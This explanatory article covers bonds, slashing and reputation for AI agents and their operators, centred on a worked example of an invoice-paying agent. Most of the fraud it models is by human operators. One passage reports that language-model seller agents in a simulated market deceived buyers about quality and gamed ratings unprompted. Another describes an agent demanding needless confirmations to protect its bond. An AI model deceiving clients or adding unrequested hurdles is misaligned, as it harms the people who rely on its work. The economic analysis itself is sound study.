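# Staked Reputation and Bonded Deposits for AI Agents and Their Operators

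## What a deposit adds to a good record

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, such as by doing paid work or making payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gains or loses by what it does. Clients who have never dealt with an agent tend to judge it by its record, which is the visible history of its identity: its age, completed work, ratings and penalties. But a software identity costs almost nothing to make, so an operator with a bad record can discard it and start again. One answer is a stake, which is anything of value that its owner will lose if someone proves a stated offence. The simplest kind is a bond, or deposit, which is money or another asset that someone other than the owner holds and returns if nobody proves an offence. Taking part or all of a stake as a penalty is called slashing.

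Agents have only recently gained the means to trade with strangers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) traces these from x402, a protocol of May 2025 that lets software pay for data or computation over the web, to two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 (August 2025) sets up public registries of agents and of feedback about them. ERC-8183 (February 2026) locks up a client's payment until an evaluator, which can be a person, program or panel, accepts or rejects the work. An entry in the ERC-8004 registry gives an agent what the paper calls a protocol identity, a lasting token with a public history, but not an economic identity, because nothing ties the token to a person or company that would suffer for misconduct.

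### An agent that pays invoices

Take an agent that pays bills for small firms. A client hands over $10,000, the agent checks the invoices and pays the suppliers, and then it moves on to the next client. It never holds more than one client's money, so $10,000 is the most its operator could steal in one go, by sending the payments to an account of its own. Write G for the gain from cheating once; here G is $10,000. The agent has worked for two years and paid 1,200 invoices for 40 firms, with good ratings and no penalties. Because of that record it brings in $250 a month more profit than an unknown agent would. The operator can earn 1 percent a month on its money elsewhere. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements.)

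Let V be the future profit the operator loses when someone proves the theft. If the operator can never get another name, it loses $250 a month for good, which is worth $25,000 today at a discount rate of 1 percent a month. If it can come back under a new name and build an equally good record within a year, it loses $250 a month for twelve months, which is worth about $2,800 today, or $3,000 in round figures. G falls between these two values of V, so the record is enough to keep this operator honest if its name is permanent, but far from enough if it can start again under a new one.

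### Why future business keeps a seller honest

The reasoning behind V is older than software agents. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises and buyers can judge quality only after paying. In their model, every buyer hears about a cheat by the next round of purchases, and nobody buys the good product from that seller again. But if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, an honest seller makes no profit on future sales, so it has nothing to lose and cheats. Buyers therefore have to pay more than good work costs. This price premium gives the seller a stream of future profit, and the seller stays honest as long as the present value of that stream is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

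High profits attract rivals, and Klein and Leffler argue that this competition leads firms to spend the premium on assets that become worthless if the firm loses its customers, such as a logo or an expensive sign. They call this brand-name capital a hostage and liken it to collateral. A cash bond serves much the same purpose as the sign, but an honest owner gets the cash back.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the size of the premium, and the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, sets out the algebra. Let c(q) be the cost of supplying quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality a seller may supply, and r the interest rate per period. Then the price of quality q has to be

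p(q) = c(q) + r · (c(q) − c(q₀)).

Suppose good work costs $100, the worst permissible work costs $60, and interest is 5 percent per period. The price is then $102, the lowest at which cheating is no more profitable than honest work. A seller that cheats takes $102 for work costing $60, keeps the $42 difference and leaves the market, a strategy Shapiro calls "fly-by-night". A seller that stays honest makes $2 every period forever, which is also worth $42, counting the current period.

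The premium depends heavily on how quickly buyers notice poor quality. In an extension of the same model, the required price in this example rises from $102 to about $125 if buyers take ten periods to notice. Such delays are a concern for an agent that pays invoices, since a client may learn of a diverted payment only when an unpaid supplier complains.

In Shapiro's model, newcomers must sell good work at the price of the worst, so they lose $40 in their first period and earn it back at $2 a period afterwards. If a newcomer could charge more than the worst work costs, somebody would enter, deliver the worst work at the higher price, and leave with a profit. Buyers can therefore trust a seller's record only because they refuse to trust newcomers.

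All of this assumes that buyers can still recognize a seller who has cheated. Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a seller whom buyers have abandoned cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. That is a reasonable simplification for a shop with a lease and a sign over the door, but it is close to false for an agent whose identity is a cryptographic key.

### When a new name is free

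Whitewashing is escaping a bad record by dropping an identity and returning under a new one. In the running example, the operator diverts a bakery's $10,000 on Friday, abandons the agent's name, and on Monday registers the same software as a new agent with no history. When names are easy to create, an operator can also fabricate a good record using Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party runs at once while pretending to be many parties. The same operator might register thirty fictitious firms, have each "hire" its agent, and collect thirty excellent ratings.

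People were shedding bad reputations by starting over under new identities long before AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a newspaper report of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. Each group that found her out banished her, and she joined another with a new story. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, list easy whitewashing among the obstacles to cooperation online, along with anonymity and mistaken reports.

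Friedman and Resnick studied how much cooperation is possible when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both members of a pair cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can see who is behind it. Each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players, say a tenth, so the average player stays for ten periods.

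If players cannot change their names, they can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule last time. A player who cheats gains 1 now but has a 90 percent chance of remaining in the game and losing 2 in the next period. Cheating therefore leaves a player worse off on average, so everyone can safely cooperate with newcomers.

If players can change names freely, the rule no longer deters cheating, because a cheat can take the extra 1, pick a new name, and be treated like any other newcomer. A stricter rule, under which one act of cheating by anyone makes everyone cheat forever, would restore full cooperation in theory. But people make mistakes, connections drop, and some players enjoy causing harm. In a large population, at least one of these happens almost every period, and once is enough to end cooperation.

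One convention does survive, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate, veterans cooperate with each other, and veterans sometimes cheat newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans need to cheat in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. A good record then has value because it exempts its owner from being cheated this way, while a player who cheats and changes names has to go through it again. The loss falls on honest newcomers, who cannot prove that they are not returning cheats. It comes to about 5 percent of what the population could have gained by cooperating fully.

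Friedman and Resnick prove that no convention does noticeably better than dues, provided that mistakes are rare, the population is large, and fewer than three players in ten leave each period. This is because veterans must on average be better off than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and starting over, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to move value from newcomers to veterans, as dues do. It is more wasteful to start newcomers on small stakes and let trust grow, because the newcomer's loss then benefits nobody.

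The loss in that game is a bearable 5 percent because the temptation is small. A cheat gains 1, about as much as one period of honest play. The operator of the invoice agent can steal $10,000, while its record brings in an extra $250 a month. For dues alone to outweigh that theft, a newcomer would have to work without the extra $250 for more than four years instead of one, and few honest operators would wait that long. The model is also optimistic in assuming that the public history is true, since Sybil identities can be used to falsify it.

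*Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (Gupta and Singh, 2013) reports a similarly harsh result for file-sharing. In its model, each participant receives service according to a reputation between 0 and 1. When identities are free and the average reputation is 0.5, a participant that shares its files does better than a whitewasher only if newcomers start at 0.036 or lower.

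### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

The obvious alternative to dues is to charge for names. Friedman and Resnick show that a suitable entry fee restores full cooperation when all players are alike. A cheat has to pay again for a new name, and newcomers who have paid no longer need to suffer bad treatment. The system could share the fees among existing players, although some would then stay only to collect them.

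Players differ in wealth, however. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, losing a given sum hurts a wealthy player one hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating gains 1 and the average stay is ten periods, so a fee has to be about 111 to deter wealthy players. Poor players can expect to gain at most 10 over their whole stay, so they will not pay it. If the fee is low enough for poor players, wealthy players can cheat and pay again. Any flat charge on agents has the same problem, because operators differ in what they can steal and in what they can afford.

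Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks a person's true identity and certifies one pseudonym for that person in a given arena, such as a marketplace. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players cooperate with certified names and distrust the rest. Nobody has to pay dues, so the poor can take part. In the running example, this identifier would raise V from $3,000 to $25,000.

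It is an attractive solution where someone can check true identities, though an operator that borrows other people's can still collect several certificates. Even a perfect identifier leaves a gap that Klein and Leffler noticed. If buyers and seller both know which sale will be the seller's last, no premium is high enough to keep the seller honest in that sale, because there is no future business to lose. An operator that has privately decided to shut down its invoice agent next week is in the same position, because its V is zero whatever its name is worth to others. A bond still deters it from cheating, as long as the holder keeps the money until the last client has had time to complain.

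### Punishing an offence and pricing an identity

A stake can punish an operator, who loses money after someone proves an offence. It can also put a price on each new identity, which the operator bears whether or not anyone proves anything. Gatta and colleagues separate the two in their model of an agent's choices, with one term for the stake that a cheat forfeits and another for the cost of getting back into business. A deposit usually doesn't do both jobs equally well, though designers often speak as if it did.

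Suppose the invoice agent's operator posts a bond of $10,000. (Whether that is the right amount depends on V and on the chance of proof.) Losing it would be a substantial punishment, but the bond puts only a low price on identities, because an operator who hasn't been convicted gets the money back. The operator bears only the lock-up cost, which is what it forgoes by not being able to use the money elsewhere. At 1 percent a month, that is $100 a month. If the theft goes unproved, the operator can withdraw the bond and whitewash by posting the same $10,000 under a fresh name, at no cost beyond the lock-up during the wait. But running fifty Sybil identities at the same time would require $500,000 in bonds and cost $5,000 a month.

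A nonrefundable fee has the opposite strengths. At $200 per identity, fifty identities cost $10,000, and nobody has to rule on misconduct. Friedman and Resnick see this as the advantage of fees over bonds, since a bond needs a central authority to do that, and people on the Internet often distrust such authorities. But the operator has spent the $200 whether or not it steals, so the fee discourages theft only through the prospect of paying another $200, which is little against a gain of $10,000.

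Escrow resembles a deposit, but it puts only the operator's pay for the current job at risk. A third party holds that payment until the parties meet stated conditions, and then releases it or sends it back. ERC-8183 provides this kind of escrow. Escrow protects a client who is buying a report or a piece of code, but the client of the invoice agent stands to lose the $10,000 it has handed over, and withholding, say, a $100 service charge would hardly deter a thief. Friedman and Resnick also describe the costs of running escrow as significant.

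| Arrangement | After honest work | After a proved theft | Price of one more identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond of $10,000 | The operator gets $10,000 back | The operator loses up to $10,000 | $100 a month in lock-up cost |
| Fee of $200 | The operator is $200 poorer | The operator is $200 poorer | $200, paid once |
| Escrow of a $100 service charge | The operator receives $100 | The operator forgoes $100 | Nothing |

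A deposit can punish misconduct without putting a price on each new identity. If a marketplace lets an operator cover all its agents with a single $10,000 bond, the marketplace can still take money from the bond when any one of them misbehaves, but adding a fiftieth agent costs the operator nothing extra. Anyone assessing a scheme therefore has to ask about punishment and price separately.

Honest operators bear the lock-up cost too. A $10,000 bond would use up $100 of the $250 a month that the record brings in, leaving the operator with less reason to protect the record. Gatta and colleagues raise the same concern about stakes in general. They also point out that a better record attracts larger sums, so a trusted agent has more to lose but can also steal more. If the invoice agent's success led clients to entrust it with $50,000 at a time, G would rise fivefold while the bond stayed at $10,000.

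### What an impostor would have to copy

To pass for this agent's equal without doing two years of honest work, an impostor would have to show two years of age, 1,200 paid invoices, good ratings from 40 firms, no penalties, and a $10,000 bond. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, and the impostor needs both. Every new identity starts with no penalties. Forty fictitious client firms can supply the ratings, and they can also generate the paid invoices by passing the same money around in a circle. Age is harder to fake, because the impostor must wait or buy an old identity.

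The bond is the only item the impostor cannot fake, but anyone with $10,000 can post one in an afternoon. It gives a client useful evidence that somebody will lose money if somebody else proves a theft, but no evidence that the 1,200 invoices were real. How much a deposit adds to the cost of a false history depends on how the scheme ties the money to the record and on the price of fake ratings.

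## Setting the size of the stake

An operator that is thinking of stealing compares a certain gain with a possible loss. The theft brings in G. If someone proves it, the operator loses its stake, S, and also V, the future profit that its record would have earned. Let p be the chance that someone proves the theft while the holder still has the stake. (It depends on what the scheme accepts as proof and on how long the holder keeps the money.) Assume too that the operator keeps the $10,000 even if someone proves the theft, because it has moved the money out of reach. Its expected loss is then p(S + V), and theft does not pay if

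p(S + V) ≥ G, which is the same as S ≥ G/p − V.

For the invoice agent, G is $10,000. If p is 0.8, S and V must total at least $12,500. The longer a thief would need to rebuild its record under a new name, the smaller the bond can be, because the thief loses the extra $250 a month until then.

| Time needed to rebuild the record | V | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | $500 | $12,000 |
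| One year | $3,000 | $9,500 |
| About a year and a half | $4,000 | $8,500 |
| For ever (the name is permanent) | $25,000 | None |

If V is small, the bond has to be larger than the sum at risk, because one theft in five goes unpunished and the penalties for the other four have to make up for it. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for games and computations that strangers run jointly online, such as poker without a dealer. If players can come back under new pseudonyms, nobody can hold them to account for quitting when they are losing. A long series of games then deters quitting no better than unconnected games do, and only a large collateral stops players from leaving.

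If V is $4,000 and the bond is $8,500, then at 1 percent a month the bond costs the operator $85 a month, or about $1,020 a year. An operator that could earn only 5 percent a year elsewhere would give up $425 a year for the same bond.

### Estimating the gain and the chance of proof

G has to be the largest theft open to the operator, not the average one, because an operator can wait for the largest client. Suppose one client in fifty hands the invoice agent $40,000 and the others hand it $10,000. The average is only $10,600, but deterring theft from the large client takes a bond of $46,000. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, derives a more general version of the condition for networks in which independent providers supply storage, wireless coverage or computing. A provider that fails an audit loses collateral and drops to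 a lower-paid tier. Because only the provider knows its own circumstances, the two penalties together have to outweigh the most tempting form of cheating in the most tempting circumstances.

The operator may also be able to steal several times before the theft becomes known. If it can serve three clients before an unpaid supplier complains, G is $30,000, and the bond has to be $33,500.

The chance of proof also needs a correction, because evaluators sometimes convict honest operators. An operator that may lose its bond anyway has less to gain by staying honest. Qazi's condition therefore uses the difference between a cheat's chance of failing the audit and an honest provider's. If an honest operator has a 1 percent chance of wrongful conviction each month, the difference is 0.79, and the smallest sufficient bond rises slightly, from $8,500 to about $8,660. The cost to honest operators rises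 much more. On average they lose $87 a month to wrongful convictions, on top of $87 in lock-up cost, which together use up most of the $250 that the record brings in.

Taking only part of a bond after an offence makes the scheme more expensive for the operator. If the holder takes half, the operator has to post twice as much to face the same loss, which doubles its lock-up cost. The designer in Qazi's model therefore always takes the whole stake.

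### Why a huge bond cannot replace checking

Checking costs money, and on paper a marketplace could save money by investigating almost nothing and requiring enormous bonds. Under the condition, a bond of $21,000 still deters the theft if p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and a bond of $96,000 deters it if p falls to 0.1.

Firms spend considerable sums on monitoring their employees, although the simplest economic theories of crime predict that they will monitor very little and punish theft very heavily. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Summers, Dickens and colleagues find two explanations most plausible: the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts, and harsh punishment damages morale.

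Many operators of AI agents don't have $96,000 for a bond. For those who do, locking it up costs $960 a month, and a single wrongful conviction could ruin them. A large bond also gives a guilty operator more reason to bribe the evaluator, which lowers p again. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) notes the same trade-off in a proposed network for AI computing, where weak verification raises the required stake, which in turn raises the barrier for honest participants.

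Qazi proves that if a profitable form of cheating is no more likely to fail the audit than honest work, no combination of stakes and rewards that depends only on passing or failing can deter it. This is a serious problem for networks that sell the use of AI models and check a sample of the answers, because a provider may be able to substitute a cheaper model whose answers look the same. Qazi advises working on verification first. The invoice agent has a similar weakness. An operator that diverts $10,000 leaves a supplier unpaid, but one that pays an inflated invoice from a friend's company may leave no sign of cheating.

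### Building a record in order to steal once

V restrains only an operator that wants the future business, and some operators build a record in order to steal later. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes several such strategies, which Kerr and Cohen had studied in online markets. In one, which Kerr and Cohen call value imbalance, a seller delivers honestly on many small sales and then uses the reputation to cheat on a very large one. In another, a seller cheats just before leaving the market. Sellers that combined strategies defeated every trust model Kerr and Cohen investigated.

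Human sellers do exploit their reputations before leaving a market. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 percent before they exit. Marketplace operators have done the same. The administrators of Evolution disappeared in 2015 with an estimated $34 million of their traders' bitcoins, according to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021).

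The preparation costs an invoice agent's operator very little, because the operator is paid for the honest work. It could spend a year paying $500 invoices, collect good ratings, accept its first $10,000 client and vanish. Since it never meant to use the record again, V is zero and only a bond of G/p, or $12,500, deters it. A designer who cannot tell this operator from the others has to ask everyone for $12,500. That costs an honest operator $40 a month more than the $8,500 bond, which seems a fair price in a market where operators come and go without notice.

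### A model in which the record sets the size of the theft

So far G has been fixed, but a better record attracts larger sums, so it raises both G and V. Gatta and colleagues built their model to find out which grows faster.

The paper describes an agent's record by its level, F, which is the average rating, and its maturity, M, which measures the evidence behind that rating. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business clients entrust to the agent in one period. Volume rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. In the paper's numerical examples, v = √(FM). An agent with a level and a maturity of 0.9 then handles 90 percent of the largest possible volume, while a newcomer with equally good ratings but a maturity of 0.01 handles less than 10 percent of it.

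In each period the agent either works honestly or steals once. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of volume. It also decides how good a service to give, and better service costs more now but improves its ratings later. It has to stake a share κS of its volume, and each staked dollar costs it a in lock-up cost per period. A thief takes a share θ of the volume, forfeits its stake, and pays a fixed cost κR to get back into business. Leaving aside what good service costs, the payoffs in the current period are

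honest work: (f − a·κS)·v

theft: (θ − κS)·v − κR.

The agent's choice also affects its record in the next period. After honest work, the level moves part of the way toward the latest rating, and the maturity moves part of the way toward the latest amount of activity. After a theft, the agent either starts a new identity with almost no record or keeps its old one with a damaged record. The model discounts money by a factor β per period, so at a β of 0.9 a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now. The value of a record is the larger of two totals, one for honesty and one for theft. Each total is the current payoff plus the discounted value of the record that follows. Gatta and colleagues prove that exactly one set of values satisfies this rule. They also prove that a better record is never worth less to the agent than a worse one, and that a higher stake requirement never makes the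 agent better off.

### The stake that deters theft without counting future business

Looking only at the current period, a designer can ask how large the stake must be for theft to pay no better than honest work, whatever the agent's record. The answer is

κS ≥ [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a),

where v(1,1) is the volume of an agent with perfect ratings and a full history. This agent sets the requirement because the fixed cost of starting again weighs least on the agent with the most business. The numerator is what it gains from theft, per dollar of volume, beyond the fee it could have earned honestly. The denominator is slightly less than 1 because a staked dollar costs a thief the whole dollar but also costs an honest agent a.

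With θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κR = 0.05, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.05, the threshold is 0.59/0.95, or about 0.62 of the volume handled. An agent that handles $10,000 at a time would have to stake about $6,200. The invoice agent can steal everything it handles, so its θ is 1. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises to about 0.94.

Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic and offer it as one way to set the stake. It is a conservative guard against theft, provided that an honest agent has better prospects than a thief, because it gives no credit for future business. But it doesn't ensure good work, since the calculation leaves out the cost of good service. At this stake, an agent earns no more by stealing than by staying in business and making no effort. A client's money would be safe from theft, but the agent might still pay the same invoice twice.

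### How a better record can raise the temptation to steal

The result changes once future business counts. The algebra is simplest if records change so slowly that F and M stay practically where they are. An honest agent then earns (f − a·κS)·v in every period, which is worth (f − a·κS)·v/(1 − β) today. A thief collects (θ − κS)·v once and starts again from the same low point, whatever its old record was. An extra dollar of volume therefore adds θ − κS to the value of theft and (f − a·κS)/(1 − β) to the value of honesty. To see which is larger, look at the sign of

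(θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + a·κS.

If it is positive, the temptation to steal grows as the record improves. If it is negative, a better record makes the agent more reliable.

Both cases occur at ordinary values, such as θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 as before, with β = 0.9 and a = 0.03. Without a stake, the expression equals +0.010, because an extra dollar of volume is worth 70 cents to a thief and only 60 cents to an honest agent. A stake of 30% of the volume lowers the extra dollar's value to 40 cents for a thief and 51 cents for an honest agent, so the expression falls to −0.011.

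A positive sign means that each improvement in the agent's record brings it closer to the point where theft pays, not that it will steal. The paper's formulas also give that point. Suppose that starting again costs 0.05, as before, and that a new identity begins with a level and a maturity of 0.01. Without a stake, the agent stays honest until it handles about 45 percent of the largest possible volume, and beyond that it does better by stealing. Unlike Kerr and Cohen's sellers, who planned fraud from the start, its operator may have intended to work honestly until the agent became successful enough for theft to pay.

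In the same example, a stake of about 8 percent of volume is enough to make honesty the better choice at every volume, whereas the one-period threshold would be about 61 percent. The gap is the value of future business. It is wide here because records hardly change, so an agent that starts again stays small. If a thief could regain its old volume within a few periods, the necessary stake would be much closer to 61 percent. Anyone relying on the lower figure should first find out how quickly new agents in the market build up their business.

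The sign also depends heavily on β. With no stake, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 brings the expression to −0.025, so a better record strengthens honesty on its own. Gatta and colleagues suggest setting β closer to 1 the more often an agent's clients arrive. An agent that does a few large jobs a year would then need a stake more than an agent that does many jobs a day, even if both handle the same amount of money.

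Gatta and colleagues checked these formulas by solving the full model numerically. When each period replaces only a thousandth of the old record, the formulas and the full solution give almost the same set of agents who steal. As that share rises to a fifth, the results differ more, and an improvement in the record may increase the temptation to steal for some agents and reduce it for others.

### When locking up a dollar costs more than losing it

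Raising the stake does not always discourage theft. A one-unit increase in κS changes the expression above by a − (1 − β), so the direction depends on whether the lock-up cost a is below or above 1 − β. If β is 0.95 and a is 0.075, locking up a dollar permanently costs $1.50 in today's money, whereas losing it costs $1. The stake in this model is a share of volume, so a thief that starts again with little business has to lock up very little. For an agent that handles enough money, escaping the lock-up cost can be worth more than the extra stake it forfeits, and a larger stake then makes theft more tempting.

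Gatta and colleagues prove that, for records that do not change, raising the stake never makes theft the better choice for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest, though it may narrow the advantage of honesty. They assume that the lock-up cost per staked dollar is less than the fee per dollar of volume, so honest work stays profitable at any permitted stake. They leave open what happens when the lock-up cost uses up the whole fee, but suspect that such a stake could defeat its own purpose. A $25,000 bond would cost the invoice agent $250 a month, which is all that its record brings in.

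Much of this trouble disappears if newcomers have to post the same bond as everyone else. In Qazi's model they do, so the lock-up cost is the same before and after an offence and drops out of the comparison. The simple condition S ≥ G/p − V relies on this. Suppose instead that a marketplace, to attract newcomers, lets them work without a bond for the roughly year and a half it takes to build up a record. A thief that starts again then saves 1 percent of the bond each month over that period, which is worth about 16 percent of the bond today. To deter the $10,000 theft, the bond for established agents has to rise from $8,500 to about $10,100.

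Gatta and colleagues also suggest lowering *a* itself, for instance by paying the operator a return on the staked money.

### How much of the record survives a theft

In the calculations above, a thief starts again under a new identity with almost nothing. Gatta and colleagues compare this with a thief that keeps its old identity and receives a bad rating. If an agent has a level and a maturity of 0.9, and each period replaces a tenth of the old record, a theft that earns the worst possible rating lowers the level to 0.81. The maturity rises slightly because the theft took place during a busy period. Volume falls from 0.90 to about 0.86, so the thief keeps 95 percent of its business. Under a new identity with a level and a maturity of 0.01, it would keep about 1 percent.

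Having to restart from nothing therefore deters theft more. Gatta and colleagues prove this for the case where a given record is worth the same under both rules. When they solved the full model, where a record's value depends on the rule, an enforced restart still generally left fewer records at which theft was profitable.

This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick, whose cheats benefit from taking new names, because in both models the deterrent is the business that a cheat loses. Friedman and Resnick's cheats lose nothing when other players treat newcomers as well as veterans, whereas a newcomer in the model of Gatta and colleagues gets hardly any work. A thief that can choose will use whichever identity leaves it better off, which may well be the old one. If the invoice agent has forty five-star ratings and the bakery that it robbed adds a one-star rating, the average is still 4.9. A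 client who looks only at averages would go on hiring it, and V would be close to zero. To make the thief lose its record, the marketplace has to attach the proved offence to the identity and close that identity, or at least display the offence where no client can miss it.

### Why honest agents work less hard under a larger stake

A stake that prevents every theft can still make the service worse. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that never steals and find that raising the stake never increases the effort it puts into its work, and may reduce it. An agent invests in good service because better ratings bring more volume later, and each dollar of that volume earns it the fee minus the cost of the stake, f − a·κS. With the one-period threshold of 0.62 and a lock-up cost of 0.05, the stake costs the agent about 3 cents of a 6-cent fee. Extra business is then worth about half as much, so the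 agent has less reason to work for it.

An agent's effort tends to fall as the level of its ratings rises, because an agent with excellent ratings gains little business from improving them. Effort tends to rise with the maturity of the record, since good ratings attract more work when there is a long history behind them. A bond does nothing to stop a highly rated agent from reducing its effort, because poor work is seldom a provable offence. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a designer should choose the smallest stake that prevents theft.

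### Applying the model to a real market

In the model, a thief always loses its whole stake. If it instead loses the stake only with probability p, but still always pays the cost of starting again, the denominator in the one-period comparison changes from 1 − a to p − a. At p = 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.62 to about 0.79 of volume. If p is a or lower, no stake is large enough.

The model assumes that the operator cares only about profit and calculates it correctly, but actual agents and their operators may do neither. Lei and colleagues built a simulated market in which buyers and sellers were all copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Each seller decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. When only ratings restrained them, sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. Sellers could also attach a warrant, a sum in escrow that a buyer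 could claim by showing that the product was worse than advertised. Deception fell when the market enforced these warrants, as the deterrence condition would suggest. But a justified challenge always succeeded in this market, so the experiment offers little evidence about cases where proof is weak. Lei and colleagues also cite research finding that people respond to how a rule is framed and whether anyone can enforce it, as well as to the expected payoff.

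The numbers in the model are also illustrative, since Gatta and colleagues chose θ, f, β and the other parameters without fitting them to any market. They treat ratings as the predictable result of good or bad work, with no luck or evaluator bias. The direction of their results is worth taking seriously, but the values 0.62 and 8 percent are not suitable for a contract. A marketplace would have to measure its own largest sum at risk, the share of thefts it proves, and the time new agents need to build up their business.

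### Signs that a stake is too small or too large

The clearest sign that a stake is too small is that the value an agent handles grows while its stake stays the same. A bond of $8,500 deters thefts of up to p(S + V), which is $10,000 in the running example. If clients start to entrust the agent with $50,000 and V, the extra profit from its record, does not change, the bond has to rise to $58,500. If V also grows fivefold, to $20,000, a bond of $42,500 is enough. Instead of repeatedly raising the bond, a marketplace can limit the agent to holding $10,000 at a time.

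An assessor should also watch for changes that could make a bond too small. If new agents once needed 18 months to win a full set of clients and now need two, V has dropped from $4,000 to $500, and the old bond is $3,500 too small. An agent that has paid only small invoices and suddenly seeks a very large client deserves attention. So does an operator that forfeits a bond and posts another the same week, since it may regard the loss as a business expense. A marketplace that has never seized a bond cannot conclude that its bonds are large enough, because its operators may be honest or it may be failing to prove their thefts.

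When a stake is too large, small operators with good records leave or never apply, and those who remain can borrow cheaply. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies made up of AI agents, includes a calculation in which an agent must lock up $376,259 for a single high-risk task. The agent gets the money back if it completes the task, but few small firms could raise that much. With the setting *AgentCity* recommends for such tasks, the stake falls to about $324,000, and locking it up costs about $89 a day.

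A bond that is too high may also affect the work itself. Fees may rise to cover the lock-up cost, or ratings may slip even though thefts are rare, as we would expect from Gatta and colleagues' result on effort. Operators may also become too careful. Qazi points out that heavy penalties can make it worthwhile to choose a costlier way of working merely because it is less likely to fail an audit. An invoice agent that demands three confirmations before it pays a $40 bill may be protecting its bond more than its client. The marketplace may then do better to improve its checking and lower the bond. If it could raise p from 0.8 to 0.95, a bond of about $6,500 would deter the $10,000 theft as well as $8,500 does now.

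## Tying the stake to the record so that a newcomer cannot copy it

To match the invoice agent, an impostor needs good ratings from 40 firms and a history of 1,200 paid invoices. The protection a deposit adds to that record depends first on how much it would cost to fake the same history without a deposit. The best evidence on that cost comes from the Ethereum standard ERC-8004.

### What a false history costs without a stake

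*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry holds clients' feedback, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The draft calls for more security when more is at risk, as in medical diagnosis compared with ordering a pizza. But it leaves stakes and slashing to outside validation services, so the ratings a client finds when looking up an agent are not backed by money.

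In the August 2025 draft, an agent had to authorize a client's feedback in advance. The version that went live in January 2026 checks only that the reviewer is not the agent's registered owner or operator, and an owner can get around that with a second wallet. Reviewers may attach evidence that they hired the agent, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of this infrastructure, points out that this is optional.

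*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, network fees and payments. The data included 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The Validation Registry was not yet running on any of the three chains. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

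| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Number of reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The costs are so low because the median agent has so few ratings that one more top rating lifts its average past 90, and the only expense is the network fee for that rating. Even a long history of 1,200 ratings would cost only about $66 on Ethereum and $3.24 on Base at these fees, not counting the cost of setting up the wallets.

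So far, little money depends on these scores. The median agent on Base had received $0.70, among those to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments. That is 259 times the cost of changing its score, but such a small sum is weak evidence of how people would behave if a good record gave them access to $10,000.

### How far to trust the Sybil flags

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer and traced these payments back to their sources. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, unless it was a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain).

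Wallets with the same first funder do not necessarily have the same owner. An exchange that pays out coins to its customers may be the first funder of thousands of unrelated wallets. Xiong and colleagues call their groups "candidate" campaigns, give no error rate, and do not discuss exchange wallets. The true shares could therefore be well below the flagged ones. They could also be higher in places, because the method misses anyone who funds each wallet from a separate source.

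The largest groups' behavior suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator paid for 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive.

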